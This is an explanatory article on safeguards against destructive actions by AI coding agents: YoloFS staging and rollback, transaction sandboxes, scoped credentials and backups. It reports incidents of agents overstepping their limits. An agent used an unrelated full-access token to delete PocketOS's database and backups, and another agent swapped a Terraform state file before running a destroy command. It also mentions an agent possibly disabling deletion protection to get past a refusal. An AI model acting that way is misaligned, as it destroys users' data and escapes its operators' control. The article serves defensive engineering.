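YoloFS can return to an earlier state because it takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal. The entries between two consecutive markers show what one command changed, and the agent receives a summary of them. If a later command writes to a file already in the store, YoloFS makes a new copy so that the earlier version survives. To go back, it replays the journal up to the chosen marker and installs the resulting override tree. It keeps the abandoned steps, so the user can examine them later and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

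In the bulk renaming that destroyed 883 files, YoloFS would have kept the original files in the base while the agent or the user discovered that the new names collided.

Only the user can *commit*, which applies the staged changes to the real files. YoloFS recognises commands that come from the agent's side and refuses their requests to commit, change the access rules or answer a permission prompt. The user can also discard all the changes by aborting the session, or leave them staged for later. Waiting is risky because a commit replaces the file on disk with the staged one, so it could overwrite an edit the user has made there in the meantime. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

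In the paper's speed tests, YoloFS read and wrote files about as fast as ext4, a standard Linux file system. Committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds. But YoloFS runs only on Linux, so it would not have helped the Windows users whose drives Cursor emptied.

### Why secrets need a decision in advance

Reading a password file changes nothing on the disk, so there is nothing to restore, but the password may already be in the model's input on a company's server or on its way to an attacker. YoloFS therefore has to allow or block such reads before they happen.

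In YoloFS, each path can have one of five rules: allow everything, allow reading only, allow reading but ask before writing, ask about any access, or refuse. When a rule requires asking, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user which file the program is trying to access and whether it is trying to read or write. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access. Landlock and similar mechanisms can't pause a program to wait for the user's answer.

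In the earlier example of a tampered software package, YoloFS would stop the build command and ask for permission when it tried to access the user's login key, but would allow the change to the shell settings in the staging area. The agent would then see both events in the summary, return to the previous snapshot and try another package.

This protection depends on the access rules. Users normally allow full access to the project folder, where programmers often keep files containing cloud keys. A command could read such a key without a permission prompt and send it elsewhere, and neither rolling back nor aborting would make the key secret again.

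### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test whether agents would use the undo function, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly does damage. For example, a code formatter also deletes documentation, and a packaging command deletes the source code.

The tasks varied in how easily an agent could discover the damage beforehand. In three tasks, a single readable script caused the damage. In another three, the agent had to follow build instructions to a further script, and in two it had to follow a chain of three or more steps. The last three used compiled programs without source code.

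Claude Code and Copilot ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gemini CLI on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Only Claude Code was also tried with YoloFS.

| Agent | Damage to the real files | Asked the user | Failed to run the command | Reversed the damage itself | Left the damage staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Codex | 0 | 11 | 0 | – | – |
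| Copilot | 10 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Gemini CLI | 9 | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Codex asked the user every time because its sandbox had blocked the command, not because it had found the damage. Its question showed the command but none of the hidden effects, so the researchers counted these cases as neither successes nor failures. Claude Code and Copilot each had one better-informed success. Claude Code analysed a compiled program before running it, Copilot read through the packaging scripts, and both then asked the user.

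With YoloFS, Claude Code received a list of changed files after each command but no instruction to look for damage. In one task, it saw that a program for checking code had deleted two files, found this unusual for such a tool, and rolled back the changes. In the three cases it left to the user, the damage seemed to fit the task. A deployment script copied the source code and deleted the original, an installer replaced the project's settings with standard ones, and a repair program reset two settings files. Claude Code accepted these changes as normal, but they were still staged.

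No real files were damaged in any of the 11 tasks because changes don't reach them until a user commits. The more interesting result is that Claude Code reversed the damage in eight tasks, including two of the three with readable scripts and two of the three with compiled programs. Hiding the cause made little difference, probably because the agent was judging the effects. But with only 11 tasks, even if they were a random sample of such commands, the result would be consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%.

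YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* summarises the comparison as 11 out of 11 with YoloFS and 0 out of 11 for every ordinary agent. This is too generous to YoloFS. It counts as caught the three changes that Claude Code wrongly accepted, because a user could still reject them, but it gives Claude Code and Copilot no credit for the two cases in which they found the damage and asked the user about it.

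The researchers kept the projects small, at 10 to 41 lines of code, so that agents could inspect them easily. This should have helped the ordinary agents, but it also kept the lists of changes short. Two missing files are much easier to notice in a short list than among the thousands of changes a large build can produce. The same people designed YoloFS, wrote the tasks and ran the tests, so an independent trial on ordinary projects would be valuable.

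### Fewer interruptions on routine work

A second experiment measured how often each system interrupts its user. Each of its 112 tasks involved one file operation, such as copying, deleting or searching. Some files were inside the project, some outside it, and some behind links.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
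| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS never prompted the user about work inside the project and usually prompted once about a path outside it. Codex prompted just as rarely because it can also write freely in the project, but it needed more tool calls because it first tried commands in its sandbox and then reran the blocked ones outside. Most of Gemini CLI's failures came from a rule against leaving the project folder.

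The figure of 0.4 excludes the final review, because the researchers counted only the moments when an agent couldn't continue without the user, and the user reads the list of changes after the agent has finished. A script answered all the prompts, choosing "don't ask again" wherever it could, so the experiment measured how many prompts appeared but not how well a person would have answered them.

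### Copies made before a risky command

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a simpler system that treats each command as a transaction. The system runs a command directly if it is on an approved list and blocks it if it is on a forbidden list. Before running any other command, the system copies the project folder. If the command reports an error, the system restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes it.

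Yan tested 10 scenarios with 80 attempts, 20 in each of four categories. The system blocked all 20 forbidden commands and restored the folder after all 20 failures. The model had only about 26 million parameters, but its size matters little for this test because copying and restoring a folder doesn't depend on the model.

But a command that deletes the wrong folder usually finishes without an error, so Yan's system would treat the deletion as a success and delete the copy that could have restored the folder. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a stricter condition, under which a transaction commits only if it meets the task's requirements and preserves rules that must always hold. For the developer who lost 48,218 files, one such rule could have been that the number of live files must not fall. Somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, but they don't have to predict which command will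 break it.

Yan reports that the system adds about 1.8 seconds per transaction, or 14.5%, but these two figures are inconsistent. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the system and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Most of the delay came from copying a 250-megabyte project. At the same speed, copying a 25-gigabyte project would take about three minutes before every risky command. Yan suggests ZFS snapshots as a faster alternative.

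*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) presents a system that separates the model from the part that can act. The model can only propose actions, and a checker in another process decides whether to carry them out. Before overwriting or deleting a file, the system saves a copy, which the user can restore with a command. By default, it keeps the last 100 copies for up to 30 days. If each deletion produces one copy, an agent that deletes 500 files in a row would leave copies of only the last 100.

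Fokou's test is larger than Yan's, with 280 attack cases and 57 legitimate ones, but it measures only blocking, and he reports no test of the undo function. The usual settings stopped 277 attacks (98.9%) and none of 50 ordinary actions. The strictest settings stopped every attack but also 18 of the 50 ordinary actions. Fokou improved the rules after early tests revealed gaps, so the final figures probably overstate how well the rules would handle new attacks.

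Parallax also has to identify what an action will change before it can save the right file. Fokou acknowledges that the checker doesn't examine the contents of scripts that a command runs, so the system may have no copy of the files those scripts delete. YoloFS avoids this problem because it intervenes at each file operation, when the path is known.

### Effects that leave the computer

None of these three systems can take back an email, a payment or a request to a cloud service to delete a database. The effect occurs on another machine, and restoring local files doesn't change it. (The next section covers protection against remote deletion.)

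Some researchers extend staging to such actions. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's outgoing actions without releasing them, and checks them together with the rest of the task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also holds back irreversible actions until a transaction commits, provided that someone has correctly classified them as irreversible. Delaying an action works for an email that can wait an hour, but less well for a payment if the agent needs the receipt number for its next step, because no receipt exists until the money has been sent.

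When an action can't wait, a *compensating action* may counteract it afterwards. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each with a compensating action C₁, C₂, C₃. If T₃ fails without having any effect, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. Suppose an agent rents a cloud server, copies customer data to it and then fails to start the application. Compensation deletes the copied data and ends the rental, but the company still pays for the hour, and anyone who read the data in the meantime still has it.

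A deletion is harder to compensate for than a rental. If a deletion *c* empties two different databases, *s*₁ and *s*₂, then E(*c*, *s*₁) = E(*c*, *s*₂), and the result doesn't show which one to rebuild. The missing information has to come from a copy made before the deletion.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and, after an error, works backwards through the log looking for compensating actions. By default, it assumes that a tool with no compensating action had no side effects. That is true of a tool that looks up the weather, but the assumption is risky for a deletion tool, which may lack a compensating action because its effect is permanent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying each action beforehand as fully, partly or not compensable, and requiring explicit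 permission for actions that are not compensable.

Even an action with a known opposite can be hard to reverse. The service may be unavailable, or the agent's access may have expired. Other people or agents may have built on the change, so reversing it would damage their work. The compensating action itself may also contain a mistake. According to *POLAR*, a system called SagaLLM has a language model write these actions while planning the work, and a model that misunderstands the task could get both the plan and its reversal wrong.

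### Would a user notice the harmful change?

YoloFS protects against the three changes that Claude Code wrongly accepted, but only if the user rejects them, and the experiments didn't test whether users would. Anthropic's test of approval prompts is discouraging, because most participants let a dangerous command through. But those participants had to judge one command after another from its text, whereas a list of changes shows what happened and the user has to read it only once.

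The longer the list of changes, the easier it is to miss a harmful one. If an agent has changed 400 files and one of the changes is harmful, a user who checks 50 files at random has a 12.5% chance of opening the harmful one. People don't choose at random, though, and a good display can direct their attention. In an example by Zhong and colleagues, one line shows that a source folder and its 47 files are gone. In the case of the 48,218 files, a similar line about tens of thousands of deletions outside the test folder would have been hard to miss.

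A wrong figure in one spreadsheet would be much harder to notice, because the list would contain only one more changed file among many the user expected to change. The user would have to open the file, compare the old and new versions, and know which figure is right. Changes that seem to fit the task are hard to notice for the same reason. Someone who asked for an installation may not be surprised by new settings, and may have forgotten which old ones mattered.

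Even after a user finds a harmful change, it is also hard to remove without losing other work. Returning to an earlier snapshot removes everything the agent did after it, and aborting discards the whole session. A user who finds one bad change after six hours of good work may be tempted to commit everything and repair the damage by hand. Once she commits, YoloFS replaces or deletes the real files, so if she has overlooked any damage, she will need a backup.

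## What protects databases, cloud storage and backups?

A user can back up her laptop to a machine that the laptop's agent can't reach. But in the cloud, a database and its backups often belong to the same account, and one stored key may control both. An agent that finds such a key can delete both with a single request, even if a sandbox protects every file on the computer the agent runs on.

### Why the service has to refuse

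Programs give instructions to a cloud service through its *API* (application programming interface), a set of requests that the service accepts over the internet. Each request includes a credential, often a *token*, a long string of characters that works like a password. The service checks what the token permits, then carries out or refuses the request. It has no information about a sandbox on the sender's computer, and it usually can't distinguish an agent's request from one sent by a person or a script.

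A local sandbox can keep the agent from reading the token or connecting to the service, but an agent that has to install a new version of a website may need the token and the connection. Once it has them, only the service can prevent a deletion. The service acts as Anderson's reference monitor, with a table of permissions that has a row for each credential.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. The company's founder described the incident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*,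 a virtual disk at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

The agent needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token also allowed every other operation in the account. The agent sent one request, and Railway's API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production database on the volume and its backups.

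The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That explanation is consistent with its task but doesn't establish what caused the deletion. Crane had also given the agent written safety rules, but they didn't prevent the deletion.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

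### What PocketOS got back

Crane announced soon after his post that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Railway says the customer has all its data again (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Nobody outside the two companies seems to have checked, but Crane had already contacted lawyers and had little reason to play down a loss. Early reports, such as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describe the loss as it stood when Crane wrote his post, before the recovery. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also lists "significant data loss".

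The reported times differ because they measure different things.

| Reported time | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 9 seconds | The deletion |
| More than 30 hours | From the deletion to Crane's post |
| About two days | From the deletion to Crane's announcement that the data was back |
| 30 minutes | From contact between Crane and Railway's chief executive to the recovery |

The OECD summary treats the 30 hours as the length of the outage, but PocketOS was already running on old data by the time of the post, and the missing three months of data came back later. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway both gave the 30-minute figure, while TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds* gives "within an hour". Both figures are for how quickly Railway could restore the data once the right person was involved, but PocketOS took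 about two days to recover.

It is less clear which copy Railway used. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. He also writes that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, which suggests they may have survived too. Railway's current documentation page, *Backups*, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

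On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer deleted the wrong volume with the same type of request and asked whether Railway had a copy of its own (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions in the dashboard, Railway's website for managing an account. The employee didn't offer a disaster backup. Railway's staff thus knew before the PocketOS incident that API deletions had no recovery period, and customers could not count on getting their data back as PocketOS did.

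### The founder's and the provider's explanations

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, but he argues that instructions to a model are only advice and that the services the model uses have to enforce the limits. He criticises Railway for deleting a production volume without confirmation, for issuing tokens with too many permissions, and for storing backups with the data they were meant to protect.

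Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had used an outdated part of the API that lacked delayed deletion. Abdelwahab concedes that although narrower tokens existed, Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and the easiest path gave too much access.

Crane also claims that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. He seems wrong about environments, because Railway's *Public API* describes tokens that work in only one of a project's environments, and Abdelwahab lists them among the existing options. But Crane is right about operations. When a customer asked in August for a token that could only read data, another user replied that Railway had none (dimau, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*). So even if PocketOS had chosen the narrowest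 type, a token for managing the production system's web addresses could presumably still delete the production database.

After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through the API, a change it announced on 1 May (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). It also began to delay the deletion of the backups. In August, it added a way to cancel the deletion of a storage container during the waiting period (*Changelog #0303*, 2026).

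### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Two months before the PocketOS incident, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind DataTalks.Club's online courses, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. Grigorev (2026) describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code to operate Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, which lists what it has created, and uses it to determine what to add, change or delete.

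Grigorev wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate from the set-up that ran the course platform, but he combined them, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he started on a new laptop and forgot that Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began recreating them. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new items, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

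While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop so the agent could compare the two. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would use Terraform's command for removing everything on the list, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. Terraform deleted the database, the private network and the servers.

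Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake alone had only created duplicates. The removal command became dangerous when the agent changed the state file. With the newer state file in place, the same command would have removed the duplicates and left the course platform running, so a filter that read only the command could not have distinguished the two outcomes. Grigorev says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform, so he was not a beginner.

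AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m., but the automatic backups had disappeared with the database. Around midnight, Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. He reports no missing data, but if the snapshot dated from 2 a.m. on the day of the deletion, it would have lacked up to 21 hours of students' work.

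Grigorev and Crane both recovered their data from copies they hadn't known they could use. The copies survived because the customers' credentials didn't give access to destroy them, but neither customer had arranged or tested them.

### Credentials that can do less

A token for managing web addresses should not be able to delete a disk. Some providers have offered tokens with such limits for years. In 2024, DigitalOcean replaced its two options, permission to read everything or to change everything, with permissions for particular actions, such as creating a server (DigitalOcean, 2024). If PocketOS's agent had been using a limited token, the provider would have refused its deletion request.

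Withholding a dangerous permission doesn't help when the task requires it. Grigorev's agent was supposed to delete resources in a clean-up, and a token without deletion rights would have prevented that. Limiting the token to the new website's resources would have protected the course platform, but only if he had kept the two separate.

Snowflake's *Sep 3, 2026* (2026) introduces a limit that administrators of its database service can set on what agents may do. An agent can perform an action only if both the user's permissions and this limit allow it, so a user may still be able to delete a table when her agent can't. But the limit applies only when the service recognises that an agent is active. An agent that found an ordinary database password and used it in its own script might look like any other program.

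Giving the agent its own account avoids this problem. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends doing this, granting the agent as few permissions as possible, and recording everything it does. The record also helps investigators separate the agent's actions from the user's after an incident.

Short-lived credentials protect against forgotten tokens. If PocketOS's token had expired an hour after its creation, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry doesn't protect against an agent that holds a valid token for its current task, since nine seconds is enough to do the damage. Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* describes a related measure, in which tokens have a format that scanning programs can recognise, so that Cloudflare can revoke leaked ones automatically. But a scanner that searches public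 websites wouldn't find a token on a developer's own disk.

Separate accounts for test and production systems limit the harm when an agent misjudges where it is working, because a credential for the test account gives no access to the production account. PocketOS had separate environments, but its token worked in both. Railway now recommends that agents connect through a server that issues short-lived tokens for the workspaces and projects the user selects. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project if the user selected that project too, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too optimistic.

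### Locks, delays and second approvers

*Deletion protection* is a setting that makes a service refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. It works well against accidents like Grigorev's, in which one command removes a long list of things. He has since turned it on in both Terraform and AWS, but he points out that anyone with enough rights can still remove it. An agent might do so to get past a refusal, so the right to change the setting should belong to a credential that the agent doesn't have.

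*Delayed deletion* hides the data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. It would have spared PocketOS most of the trouble, because Crane noticed the loss at once. But a 48-hour waiting period would be too short if an agent deleted a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

The delay also covers only certain operations. Abdelwahab's statement that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is true at most of the request that hit PocketOS. On 7 May, a customer replaced a volume, lost its contents, and learned from the reply that the 48-hour period applied to deleted volumes, not wiped ones (muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*). Another customer lost the tables inside a running database (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). There was no deleted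 volume to restore, and a forum member explained that Railway can't reverse individual database commands.

*Write-once storage* lets users add files but not change or delete them before a set date. Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, has a strict mode in which not even the account's main administrator can shorten the period. A stolen or misused credential therefore can't be used to empty the storage, so it suits backups. It can't hold a working database, because a database changes all the time.

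A locked file may still become useless if the owner has encrypted it and an agent destroys the key. AWS imposes a waiting period of at least seven days before it deletes an encryption key, but administrators need to notice the request in that time. The lock also preserves bad data, so it needs to cover versions from before any likely damage.

Another option is to require a second approver for irreversible actions. Crane proposes a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. But an agent can type a name, so a message to another device is safer, provided the agent can't read it. Prisma, which makes database tools for developers, blocks agents it detects from running its most destructive commands until a human consents. Because that check is in Prisma's tool, an agent can avoid it by connecting to the database directly. A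 check in the database service would cover both routes.

The approver also needs to know what will be deleted. A busy colleague who is asked to approve the deletion of volume 3d2c has little reason to stop it unless the request also states that the volume contains the production database and last changed four seconds ago.

### Why two copies can be as risky as one

If a company's database has a 1% chance of being deleted in a given year, its backup has a 1% chance of failing, and the two events are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. But if one credential can delete both copies, and whoever misuses it does delete both, the chance of losing both is about 1%, so the backup adds almost no protection against this kind of loss.

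Most real cases probably lie in between. Let *c* be the chance that whatever deletes the database also deletes the backup. If the backup doesn't disappear in this way, it still has its own 1% chance of failure. The yearly chance of losing both is then

0.01 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.01)

| Chance that the deletion also reaches the backup (*c*) | Yearly chance of losing both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
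| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even at 10%, the risk is about eleven times as high as with an independent backup. Buying more reliable storage barely lowers it, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from *c*. More copies don't help either if the same credential controls them all.

Backups need their own credentials, preferably in another account, as well as the separate storage location that Crane demands. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, in a version from before the incident, lists separate requests for deleting a volume and deleting a backup. An agent with a sufficiently powerful token could have deleted a backup on another continent by sending the second request. The system that makes the backups should be able to add new copies but not delete old ones.

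Grigorev's new backups are a clear improvement. He now keeps some of them outside Terraform's control and stores extra copies in Amazon S3, which retains earlier versions of deleted files. But he doesn't mention putting the copies in a separate AWS account. If they share an account with the database, a credential with full rights could probably still delete both the database and every version of the copies.

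In its advice on ransomware, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency makes the same recommendation for a different reason. It recommends offline, encrypted backups and regular tests because many ransomware programs search for any backup they can reach. In an interview with USENIX, the administrator Ski Kacoroski said he had never considered that an attack could destroy his backup stores so easily. No credential works on an offline copy while it is disconnected, but someone has to connect it to make a new backup, and anything saved since the last connection is unprotected.

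Continuous backups let customers recover more recent data. With Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery*, a database sends a record of its changes to separate storage, and the customer can restore it to a chosen moment within about the last four weeks for PostgreSQL or the last seven days for MySQL. The service creates the restored database alongside the original, which it leaves unchanged. The customer who lost his tables could have restored his database to the minute before the mistake if he had turned this on beforehand.

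The archive isn't fully independent, though. The restored database receives a key that can write to the archive as well as read it, and Railway offers no read-only key. An agent that finds this key in the restored database's settings could presumably damage the history needed for the next recovery.

### Testing whether a backup works

A failed backup often goes unnoticed until someone needs it. If a backup has a 1% chance of breaking each year and nobody tests it, the chance that it is broken after five years is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If daily tests caught every fault and someone repaired it immediately, a fault could last only about a day.

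Grigorev now tests his backups automatically. At about three every morning, a program creates a database from the backup AWS made an hour earlier, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. It then counts the rows in one table to check that the database works, and shuts it down. This leaves him a recent copy that he can start if the original fails, and he pays only for its storage. Once the new copy has passed the check, the program deletes the previous day's copy.

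Counting rows shows that a table exists and that the database can read it, but the count would be the same if an agent had replaced every email address with a false one. A better test could compare totals with the previous day's, open a few known records, and run the application on the restored copy. The program that deletes old copies also needs care, because it has permission to delete databases and a mistake in its target could remove the live one.

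The test should also include the people who would carry out the recovery. An organisation may have an intact copy that nobody can open because the only administrator with the password is on holiday. In the PocketOS case, the technical recovery reportedly took half an hour, and most of the delay came before it began.

### Storage, slower work and erasure

Old versions of a database take up less space if each backup saves only what has changed. Suppose a database takes up 500 gigabytes and 2% of it changes each day. Thirty complete copies would need 15 terabytes, but one complete copy and 29 daily records of changes would need only 790 gigabytes. The second method is more fragile, because damage to the complete copy makes all the later records useless. Railway estimates that continuous recovery produces a few gigabytes of compressed changes a day for a database under steady use.

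Deletion delays also affect harmless work. A company may create 100 temporary five-gigabyte databases a day for tests and delete them when the tests finish. With a 48-hour delay, about 200 deleted databases would take up a terabyte at any time. The company could exempt its test account from the delay, which is another reason to keep test and production accounts separate. Grigorev has accepted a greater slowdown. His agent can no longer run Terraform commands, so he reviews each plan and runs it himself.

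Data protection law can conflict with backups that nobody can delete. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, and the organisation normally has one month to respond. If the organisation keeps backups in write-once storage for 90 days, a former customer's address may remain there for two months after that deadline. The regulation also requires an organisation to be able to restore personal data after an incident, so it can't avoid the conflict by giving up backups.

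A company can delete the address from the live database at once, keep the lock period short, and record which customers' data it has erased so that it can erase it again after restoring an old backup. The UK's data protection regulator accepts that erased data may stay in a backup until the normal schedule overwrites it, as long as the organisation doesn't use it for anything else.

Alternatively, the company can use cryptographic erase, which means encrypting each customer's data with a separate key and deleting the key to erase the data. This makes the data unreadable in every backup at once, including the locked ones. But an agent that can delete all the keys can make the whole database and its backups unreadable without altering either. The keys therefore need an independent backup, and the company has to be able to erase a single customer's key from that backup too.
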